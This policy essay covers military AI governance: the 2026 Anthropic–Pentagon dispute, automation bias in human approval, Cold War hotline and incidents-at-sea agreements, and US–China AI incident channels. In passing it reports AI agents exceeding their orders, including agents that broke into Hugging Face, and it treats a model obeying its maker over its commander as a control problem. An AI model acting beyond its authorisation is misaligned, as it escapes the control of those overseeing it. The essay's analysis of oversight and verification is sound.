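A dispute over who may limit a military model reached the courts in 2026. In July 2025, Anthropic was one of four AI companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes two exceptions the company later requested, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that today's most advanced models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for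 all lawful purposes.

After the talks collapsed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

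On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe, explains the reasoning. According to the government's evidence, Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The majority found this fear reasonable. It also held that the law did not require hostile intent by the company, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

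The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The court was satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026), and its challenge was still pending in mid-November. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the military was not using Claude for "war activities".

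Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, writes that the military regarded Anthropic's insistence on human involvement as an unacceptable delay. That may have been part of the dispute, but the appeals court's decision concerned refusals and interference by a supplier, and did not settle whether approval slows American forces. Michael made a broader complaint that Anthropic's terms forbade use in "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to a repost of his television interview in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that there were only two exceptions, or with the military's reported use of Claude in the war with Iran.

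If Anthropic is right that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon loses very little military advantage from the company's limit on them for now, because a weapon that often attacks the wrong target gives little advantage. The loss would grow as models improved, but Anthropic objected to using today's models, so it could drop the limit later.

The government's concern about authority is also reasonable, because a company executive is not in the chain of command, and a model that obeys the company instead of its commander is itself a control problem. NSPM-11 addresses this by requiring contracts to bar suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). It also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security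 Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Any requirement for human approval must then come from the government's own rules, which it can change.

A supplier could not easily enforce such a requirement. OpenAI said it would rely partly on classifiers, programs that check what a model is being used for. But a source quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* said classifiers could not confirm that a human had reviewed the decision to attack a target.

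### Doctrine and practice in China and Russia

China has not published review rules as detailed as the American directive. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Requiring that people can suspend a weapon is weaker than requiring that they approve its attacks, and a supervised automatic defence would satisfy the weaker requirement.

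Chinese military writers have discussed the opposite pressure for years. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described their speculation that combat could one day become too fast for humans to follow. Major General Zhu's 2026 case for automating decisions is similar.

Known Chinese practice is more modest than the theory. In the amphibious landing trial, the "digital chief of staff" sped up a command team by 43 per cent, but it worked alongside the officers. If staff work that took ten hours now takes seven, a commander can spend half an hour deciding whether to approve the plan and the army still saves two and a half hours. The trial is therefore evidence that China wants speed, but not that it has given up human approval to get it.

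Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but as Perimeter shows, such a rule may include arrangements for when the president is dead. For other weapons, Russia wants to define human control for itself, and the war in Ukraine gives it a strong reason to choose a loose definition. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but Russian units face jamming, as Ukrainian units do, and so have the same reason to want such a drone.

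### Whether approval catches mistakes

The delay caused by human approval is worth accepting only if the approver catches errors. Annett and Giordano concede that approval takes time but argue that it allows better judgment about proportionality and the risk to civilians. Experiments suggest that people often do not use the time this way.

In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers pictures marked as enemies or civilians. The volunteers then had to say from memory how a particular picture had been marked, and whether to attack. A robot gave its opinion, which the researchers had generated at random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They could not look at the marked pictures again, so a volunteer who was unsure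 had some reason to defer. An officer whose only information comes from the system making the recommendation is in a similar position.

In an older experiment, access to better information did not stop people from relying too much on automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), had students monitor gauges that were always correct in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, correct. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

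These volunteers were not trained officers, and training might help. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking a machine's advice.

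Trained crews have made the same mistake in war. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both men aboard, after the system misidentified the aircraft as an incoming missile. There was a person in the loop, but the British inquiry noted that Patriot crews had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice. The difference is often a person who may accept whatever the machine recommends. Khlaaf argues that if models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic says, they are also too unreliable to advise on targets. She says that generative AI is often about 50 per cent accurate, but accuracy varies so much with the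 task and the model that this figure is a poor guide to any particular military system.

Whether she is right about the line depends on how well the person checks. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. An officer who catches eight lets two mistaken attacks through, far fewer than the ten an autonomous weapon would make. An officer who has to hurry and catches only one lets nine through, so the army accepts the delay for almost no benefit. At 72 seconds per decision, the pace reportedly planned for the Maven system, the second officer seems more realistic for any target that needs careful study.

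Human approval can work when there are few alarms and the person deciding has reason for doubt. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false, partly because he knew the system was new. Getto points out that an officer facing dozens of simultaneous alerts, all marked as highly certain, would have much less chance to do the same.

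### What each measure costs

The measures that reduce military advantage least take effect before the fighting or add almost no time during it. Software can check the signature on an order in a fraction of a second. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate add no delay, but a commander may lose the chance to strike a target that moves just outside the permitted area.

| Measure | Likely military cost |
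|---|---|
| Authenticated orders and tamper-resistant logs | Little |
| Human decision to use nuclear weapons | Little, if forces can survive a first strike |
| Human decision before firing in peacetime encounters | Little |
| Human approval to attack a foreign network | Usually little |
| Human choice of target before a drone's launch | Little if the target is known, large if the drone has to search |
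| Proper human review of every target in a campaign | Fewer attacks per day, partly offset by fewer mistakes |
| Human approval to disconnect one's own computers | Large during a fast attack |
| Human approval of every missile interception | Possibly the loss of the ship |

No sensible government will accept the last two, and rivals have little reason to ask for them, because those actions are mostly defensive and affect the government's own territory or equipment. The measures near the top are compatible with the harmony table, so a government should be willing to adopt them alone.

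A military gives up real advantage when it has people review every target or keeps a person in charge of drones that search for targets. With these drones, how much it gives up depends on how often jamming cuts the link before an operator can choose a target, which probably varies a great deal from one part of a front to another.

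## What arms control between enemies shows

A government can adopt the cheapest safeguards alone, so it may wonder what it would gain by discussing them with an enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same question over nuclear weapons. Between 1963 and 1988 they made a series of agreements about accidents, unauthorised acts and dangerous encounters, while each kept thousands of warheads ready to use against the other.

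### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how quickly the two governments then set up a direct link, an idea that had made no progress in 1958. The United States proposed the link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the first teletype machines began operating on 30 August. In its proposal, the United States warned that a government might mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one and, in a crisis, might respond quickly and out of proportion.

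The agreement obliged each side to maintain its end of the line. Compliance was easy to check because operators could send a test message and wait for the reply. The agreement did not require either leader to use the line or to tell the truth on it.

The two governments exchanged 20 hotline messages during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Washington used the line to stop Moscow misunderstanding the movements of the American fleet in the Mediterranean, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The line's designers had hoped for this, but on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action if the fighting did not stop within hours, and President Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message meant to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President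 Carter said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he had used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency.

A hotline's speed can also make leaders neglect better information. Miller cites research on the 1967 war which found that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because news of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages. The same could happen after an AI incident. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the source of the Hugging Face breach until five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A president who called within an hour of a similar military incident might give an assurance that his engineers later had to correct.

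### The accidents agreement of 1971

During the arms limitation talks that began in 1969, American and Soviet delegates found that they were both worried about accidental war. They set up two working groups, one to improve the hotline and one to decide what each side should tell the other after a nuclear incident. Both groups produced agreements, which the governments signed on 30 September 1971, before they had settled any limits on missiles.

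The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, committed each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary". Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war. Both had to announce any planned missile launch that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

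The agreement contains no provision for inspection. Neither side could see whether the other had improved its locks, and since each had to do so only "as it deems necessary", there was little to check. Satellites and radars could, however, detect an unannounced missile launch. In 1988 the two governments extended advance notice to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*).

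It is harder to say how well the promise to report incidents worked. After the press reported the American false alarm of November 1979, which a training tape had caused, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter. Washington could argue that it had not been obliged to notify Moscow, since its officers had quickly recognised the mistake and saw no risk of war. Each government judged for itself whether an incident was dangerous enough to report, and the one that had made the mistake had a reason to play it down.

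This is still the closest precedent for an agreement on unauthorised AI actions. The negotiators asked each side to take precautions against accidents, report failures and limit the damage.

### Ships that met at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and each side's aircraft made threatening passes over the other's ships. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept to practical questions and avoided political attention. The two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

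The Federation of American Scientists summarises its rules. Ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, keep a safe distance when watching its ships and use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby. Crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Each navy reported incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and officers met once a year to review them.

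Compliance was unusually easy to check because violations happened in front of the people the rules protected. A captain knows when a destroyer has cut across his bow, and his crew can photograph it.

The agreement came under strain in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and it accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that this could let the Soviets claim Washington had breached the agreement, and argued that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to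 Moscow but refused the usual lavish entertainment. This annoyed their hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was a leading advocate of a larger fleet to fight the Soviets, so he had little reason to flatter them. But nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without the agreement, and his figures came from only one side.

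The agreement also did not end harassment. In 2016 the US Navy complained of several aggressive encounters with Russian forces within a year, including two in the Mediterranean in the previous month (Stars and Stripes, 2016). The Americans raised them at that year's review in Naples. Such an agreement probably works better against a reckless captain than against one whose government wants him to be reckless. This supports using it as a model for unauthorised actions, which by definition the government did not order.

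### Locks for Moscow but not for Beijing

The United States also tried to reduce the risk of an unauthorised Soviet launch without negotiating. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration reportedly told the Soviets about permissive action links, the coded locks on American weapons, partly through a public speech by a Pentagon official, in the hope that they would fit locks too. The Soviets did so, although they had not promised to and the United States could not inspect the locks. It is unclear how much this disclosure influenced them, since the Communist Party had its own reasons to keep warheads from disobedient officers.

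Chinese weapons scientists reportedly asked Washington for help with such locks in the 1990s, and Washington declined. Beijing seems to have wanted the technology itself, whereas Moscow had received the idea of a lock. Engineers build a good lock deep into the warhead, so explaining its design may also reveal how the warhead works or how to defeat the lock.

A government that wants its rival's AI agents to stay under control could follow the example of the 1960s. It could explain that its own agents need a signed order and that separate software checks the signature, without revealing the software or the keys. Much of this is already public. Information about how particular agents have got past particular safeguards is more valuable, but an enemy could use it in an attack.

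### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had similar arrangements for almost three decades. In January 1998 their defence ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea, according to FAS, and Miller dates a hotline between the two countries to that April. American officials had suggested a hotline in 1971, believing Beijing could easily accept it.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours, senior Chinese officers did not take calls from the American ambassador, a retired admiral who knew them. Diplomats ended the crisis with a letter in which the United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

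The military line failed again in February 2023, when the PLA refused the American defence secretary's call about the Chinese balloon. An American fighter had just shot the balloon down, and the Chinese defence ministry later said this had not created the proper atmosphere for talks. China's foreign ministry had said the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course, and had expressed regret. The PLA therefore refused to discuss what was, by Beijing's own account, an accident.

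One explanation is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak to foreigners in a crisis until the Party's leaders have decided what to say. Another is that Beijing does not want these arrangements to work too well. Chinese officers have long argued that safety rules encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. If the first explanation is right, early calls about an AI incident would also go unanswered, whoever caused it. The second explanation matters less for an intrusion by an AI agent, because the United States does not openly claim a right to break into Chinese networks the way it claims a right to fly near the Chinese coast.

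The 1998 agreement also lacked the detailed rules for ships and aircraft that the Soviet one had. It provided for meetings, and the two armed forces added voluntary rules only in 2014. Without such rules, officers at an annual review can exchange complaints but cannot easily agree on who was at fault.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year to check them. War on the Rocks (2026) cites its expiry as one reason to think the great powers have little desire for new arms control.

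New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits on warheads and go on announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The launch announcements, which were almost no burden to Russia, lasted longer than the inspections, which let foreigners into its military bases.

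Measures that require little from each side do not always last, however. In 2023 Russia also stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a voluntary European arrangement. The annual naval reviews have lasted better. The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, but the Americans and Russians later resumed the reviews, according to the US Navy.

### Conditions for success

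Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, then both at the think tank CNAS, compared attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They think success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. They published their findings in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and a shorter article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

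States are more likely to want a limit on a weapon if it seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less likely if it is useful in war. Usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons. A limit is workable if it clearly separates what is permitted from what is forbidden, states can comply with it and check whether others do, and only a few states need to agree to it.

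The legal form of an agreement seems to matter little. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states comply mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This weakens the case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, although a treaty can still make clear what each side expects.

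The bombing of cities in the Second World War shows why the ability to comply matters so much. Germany and Britain entered the war hoping to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler began the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A ban on unauthorised AI actions would be even more vulnerable to accidents, since every violation would be an action the government had not ordered. Fear of retaliation cannot deter an accident, though it may persuade a government to spend more on preventing one.

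A duty to report serious unauthorised actions does better on most of these conditions.

| Condition | Ban on unauthorised AI actions | Duty to report serious ones |
|---|---|---|
| States give up little of military value | Yes, but the safeguards may slow them down | Mostly, though a report may reveal a weakness |
| Clear line | No, since each state words its own delegations | Yes, if they agree on what is serious |
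| Ability to comply | Poor, because breaches are accidental | Good, once the owner knows what happened |
| Ability to check | Poor, because only the owner knows what it ordered | Partial, when the victim finds the damage |
| Few states needed | For nuclear command, yes; for cyber agents, no | Two can begin |

A government could also comply with a ban on paper by wording its delegations loosely enough to cover whatever an agent does. A government that had ordered an attack could falsely claim that an agent had exceeded its orders. It could tell the same lie under a duty to report, but it would at least have to make a statement that others could compare with the evidence.

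### An incidents agreement for uncrewed vessels

Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how uncrewed vessels behave near other ships, and perhaps on how an armed vessel signals that it is about to use more force. They could write a new text or update the existing rules for crewed ships. The agreement would govern only behaviour that others could see, so each navy could program its vessels as it liked.

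Some of the old rules would transfer easily to uncrewed boats, which can keep a minimum distance, stay out of a formation and show the correct lights. Other rules depend on there being a crew. A captain can reply to a radio warning, but an uncrewed boat that has lost contact with its base may be unable to, so the states would need to agree on a signal that means "nobody is in control at the moment". They would also need to know whose boat it was and whom to call.

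The annual review might work even better for machines than for captains. If a navy accepts that its boats come too close, it can correct the program across the whole fleet, whereas in 1983 it had to change the habits of hundreds of officers. But the next update could bring the fault back, and the other side would learn of it only from another near miss. Navies may also not wish to publish every rule, because a hostile captain who knows that a boat always gives way at 500 metres can steer it wherever he wants.

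The proposal would do much less for AI agents on computer networks. Ships that meet at sea can see each other's flags, but Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in. The states would have to rely on the agents' owner to report the break-in, so the 1971 duty to notify is a better model than the 1972 rules of the road.

### What an inspector could find out

Inspectors could examine a weapon's software to find out whether it waits for human approval, which nobody can tell from the outside. But the owner could install another version after they left, and Lamberth and Scharre point out that this is much quicker than building a secret missile.

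In the version of the assurance game where being the only restrained side is a catastrophe, a government must be more than 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before restraining itself. Suppose it starts out 60 per cent sure, and an honest rival always passes inspection. If a cheat would pass 37.5 per cent of the time, a clean report raises the estimate to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375), or exactly 80 per cent, so inspectors must catch more than five cheats in eight. But a rival that can restore the forbidden software an hour after inspectors leave will always pass, so the estimate stays at 60 per cent however many inspections there are.

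Devices that continuously monitor the software could reveal a change, but they would also give away sensitive information. If a state installed harmless improvements on the eve of a conflict, the alert could convince its rival that the state was breaking the agreement. Engineers could instead build the critical code permanently into a chip, but inspectors would then have to confirm that the chip actually controlled the weapon.

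Watching weapons from outside exposes fewer secrets. If a drone boat answers an unexpected manoeuvre within a tenth of a second, no person approved the response. A slower response does not show that a person approved it, because a programmer can add a ten-second delay. Observation can therefore sometimes disprove a claim that a human was in control, but can hardly ever prove it. States can avoid this problem by limiting something visible. For example, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban is easier to check, but it forbids many weapons that nobody was worried about.

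A tamper-resistant log could show more, and its owner would not have to hand over all of it. Each evening the owner could compute one short number from the whole day's log and send it to the rival. The number would not reveal the log's contents, but changing any entry afterwards would produce a different number. After an incident, the owner could disclose the relevant entries and prove that they belonged to that day's log. If the number is computed using the usual tree structure, the proof for one entry out of 100,000 needs only about 17 further numbers.

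This would give a hotline caller some evidence to offer. It would not prove the log was complete, since the owner could run other agents without a log. A government planning to disguise an attack as an accident could also write false entries beforehand, and an entry recording human approval would not show whether the officer had read the request.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a second processor to devices that run AI. It would check what the AI chip did and issue statements about it that outsiders could verify. A state might use it to prove that its drones required a human in the loop, without disclosing the rest of their programming. In a stricter version, the processor would prevent the AI chip from breaking the rule.

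Rivals would first have to trust the processor. Many suspect that American intelligence weakened encryption standards in the past, so China would hardly accept an American design without verifying it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own checking processor, and the device would lock if their results differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of the devices. If they examined one in 1,000, and a cheat had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one tampered device would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the cheat had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent.

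The two researchers acknowledge that the idea is still speculative for weapons. Someone would have to translate "a human in the loop" into a test that a processor could perform. An army could also replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one during a war, and inspectors could rule this out only by learning a good deal about how the weapon works.

| Method | What it could show | What it could not show | Secrets at risk |
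|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of software | What the system runs that day | What it runs next week | Weaknesses an enemy could exploit |
| Observation | That a response was too fast for a person | That a person approved a slow one | Few |
| Log with a daily number | That nobody altered an entry later | That the log is complete or was honest | Contents of the disclosed entries |
| Checking processor | That a chip followed a set rule | That the weapon still uses that chip | How the chip fits into the weapon |

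### Rules that survive a cheating rival

None of these methods is ready to enforce a limit on how armies use AI in battle. Whether that matters depends on what a state loses if it keeps a rule that its rival breaks. If Russia had secretly exceeded the New START limits, the United States could have fallen behind, so the treaty needed inspectors. But a captain who follows the 1972 rules is safer from collisions even if the other captain ignores them. A government that announces a missile test reduces the risk that its rival will mistake the test for an attack, whether or not the rival announces its own tests.

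War on the Rocks uses the distinction between arms control and confidence-building measures to defend the US–China incident channel of September 2026. The channel has no enforcement or verification and restrains neither country's AI, so it should be judged as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. Such measures are easy to abandon, and governments can come to value the negotiations more than the results. But they can also give early warning when a rival suddenly stops doing what it used to do.

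By this test, authenticated orders, expiring permissions and logs need no verification, but a promise that drones will never search for and attack targets without approval does. Even the checking processors might first be adopted for domestic reasons. Aarne and Petrie note that a country whose forces consist largely of AI systems would want strong guarantees that they obey its own chain of command.

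Reporting incidents falls in between. A government that reports honestly gains credibility that will help when it has to explain something serious. But if its rival never reports anything, the government reveals its own weaknesses without learning about its rival's, and the public may conclude that only its agents misbehave. A sensible government might therefore immediately report any incident its rival is likely to discover anyway, and share details of the rest only in exchange for details of the rival's incidents.

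### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Kissinger and Allison conceded that AI is harder to limit than missiles, because private firms develop it and rivals cannot count it. This is a strong objection to using New START as a model, but a weaker one to using the agreements of 1963, 1971 and 1972, which did not depend on counting. For example, an American and a Soviet admiral could discuss a near-collision without knowing the size of each other's fleets.

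Not all of the superpowers' safety agreements came from a fright like the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did, but the naval agreement followed a series of minor collisions, and the accidents agreement grew out of routine talks. This weakens the common argument that the superpowers cooperated because Cuba had terrified them, and that AI has caused no such fright. Armed forces may also have had more warnings about AI than the public knows. War on the Rocks says that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. It gives no further details, so this is weak evidence of how close they came. Nor would a fright guarantee quick agreement. More than four years passed between the American proposal for naval talks and the signing of the agreement.

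Some American sceptics think an agreement must wait until one side has a decisive lead, and some Chinese strategists would rather wait until China has caught up. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline even though the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. They did not agree to limit missiles until 1972, when their arsenals were closer in size. The Cold War therefore suggests that unequal rivals can agree on ways to communicate, but it gives less reason to expect them to agree on limits.

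AI differs from nuclear weapons in how often things go wrong. The 1971 agreement dealt with events so rare that each could justify a message between heads of government. AI agents may exceed their orders every week, mostly with trivial results, and a president's office could not handle that many calls. The naval reviews are a better model for small incidents, because officers collected the incidents and discussed them together. Lines between lower-ranking officials can also handle frequent calls. According to press reports that Miller cites, American and Russian officers used a special line about air operations over Syria up to ten or twelve times a day, while their governments backed opposite sides in the war.

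Nobody can prove that any of these measures prevented a war. The superpowers avoided war both before and after the hotline was set up, and historians know more about the messages leaders sent than about what would have happened otherwise. There is better evidence for smaller claims. Navies that were preparing to sink each other's ships changed particular practices after their officers complained, and they kept meeting when their governments were barely speaking.

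## Whether US–China agreements survive hostile relations

The American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan. The United States and China have no comparable record on AI, because they held no official talks on it until 2024. Since then they have met in Geneva, let the talks lapse, agreed to restart them under a new name, and made several statements about human control. The statements have lasted better than the meetings, but they require much less of the two governments.

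### From Geneva to Lima

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments published accounts of them, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls the event "setting up the table" and found no concrete outcome. A Reuters story published by Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, adds that the officials probably did not discuss who should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without another round. Joe Biden was still president for the first eight months of that gap, so the change of president explains only part of it.

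In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on arms control and non-proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, and an American official had publicly complained that China was unresponsive. Beijing therefore gave up talks it did not greatly value to protest about arms sales that mattered to it. An AI dialogue could easily become another that Washington wants more than Beijing does, which would make it convenient for Beijing to suspend.

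Four months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. An official Chinese summary made the same point. The leaders also spoke of developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". They seem to have had a sharp exchange about Taiwan at the same meeting, so the dispute that had stopped the arms control talks did not prevent the statement. But agreeing on a single statement takes less sustained cooperation than holding regular talks.

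### One agreement with two names

Under Donald Trump, the two governments said after a meeting in Busan in 2025 that they would continue to cooperate on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on the Beijing summit of May 2026, announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had also agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

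Officials prepared for these talks over the summer. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Bessent then told reporters the new mechanism would be called the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and that Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents.

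By the end of that week the White House had changed the name. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the American announcement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese version.

| | White House, 25 September 2026 | Chinese State Council, 26 September 2026 |
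|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI ("super intelligence"), according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. The difference is harmless as long as American officials treat SI as another name for AI. But if someone took the term literally, the American version of the agreement would not cover an accident involving an old and mediocre model.

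The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Xi then called at the White House for AI to remain "always under human control". The Chinese account of their meeting, which War on the Rocks compares with the American one, describes the two countries as jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI".

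### A channel with no published threshold

The White House announcement gave no date for opening the incident channel, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

Experts have suggested different thresholds for a call. Paul Triolo's likely trigger is unauthorised access by an AI agent, which is a low threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Had the victim been Chinese, the Hugging Face breach would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold produces early warnings but also many trivial calls. A high threshold avoids those calls, but the warning may come only after the victim has started to retaliate.

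Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. These categories would help officials decide whom to call, but a victim often cannot tell at first whether an intrusion is an accident or an attack. If the channel accepted only reports of accidents, a government that suspected an attack might not use it, even though that government would gain the most from an explanation.

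Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Triolo expects that a hotline would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutions. Neither government has named an office to run one.

Six weeks after the summit, the two countries were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which Bessent said that they had begun the dialogue and were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

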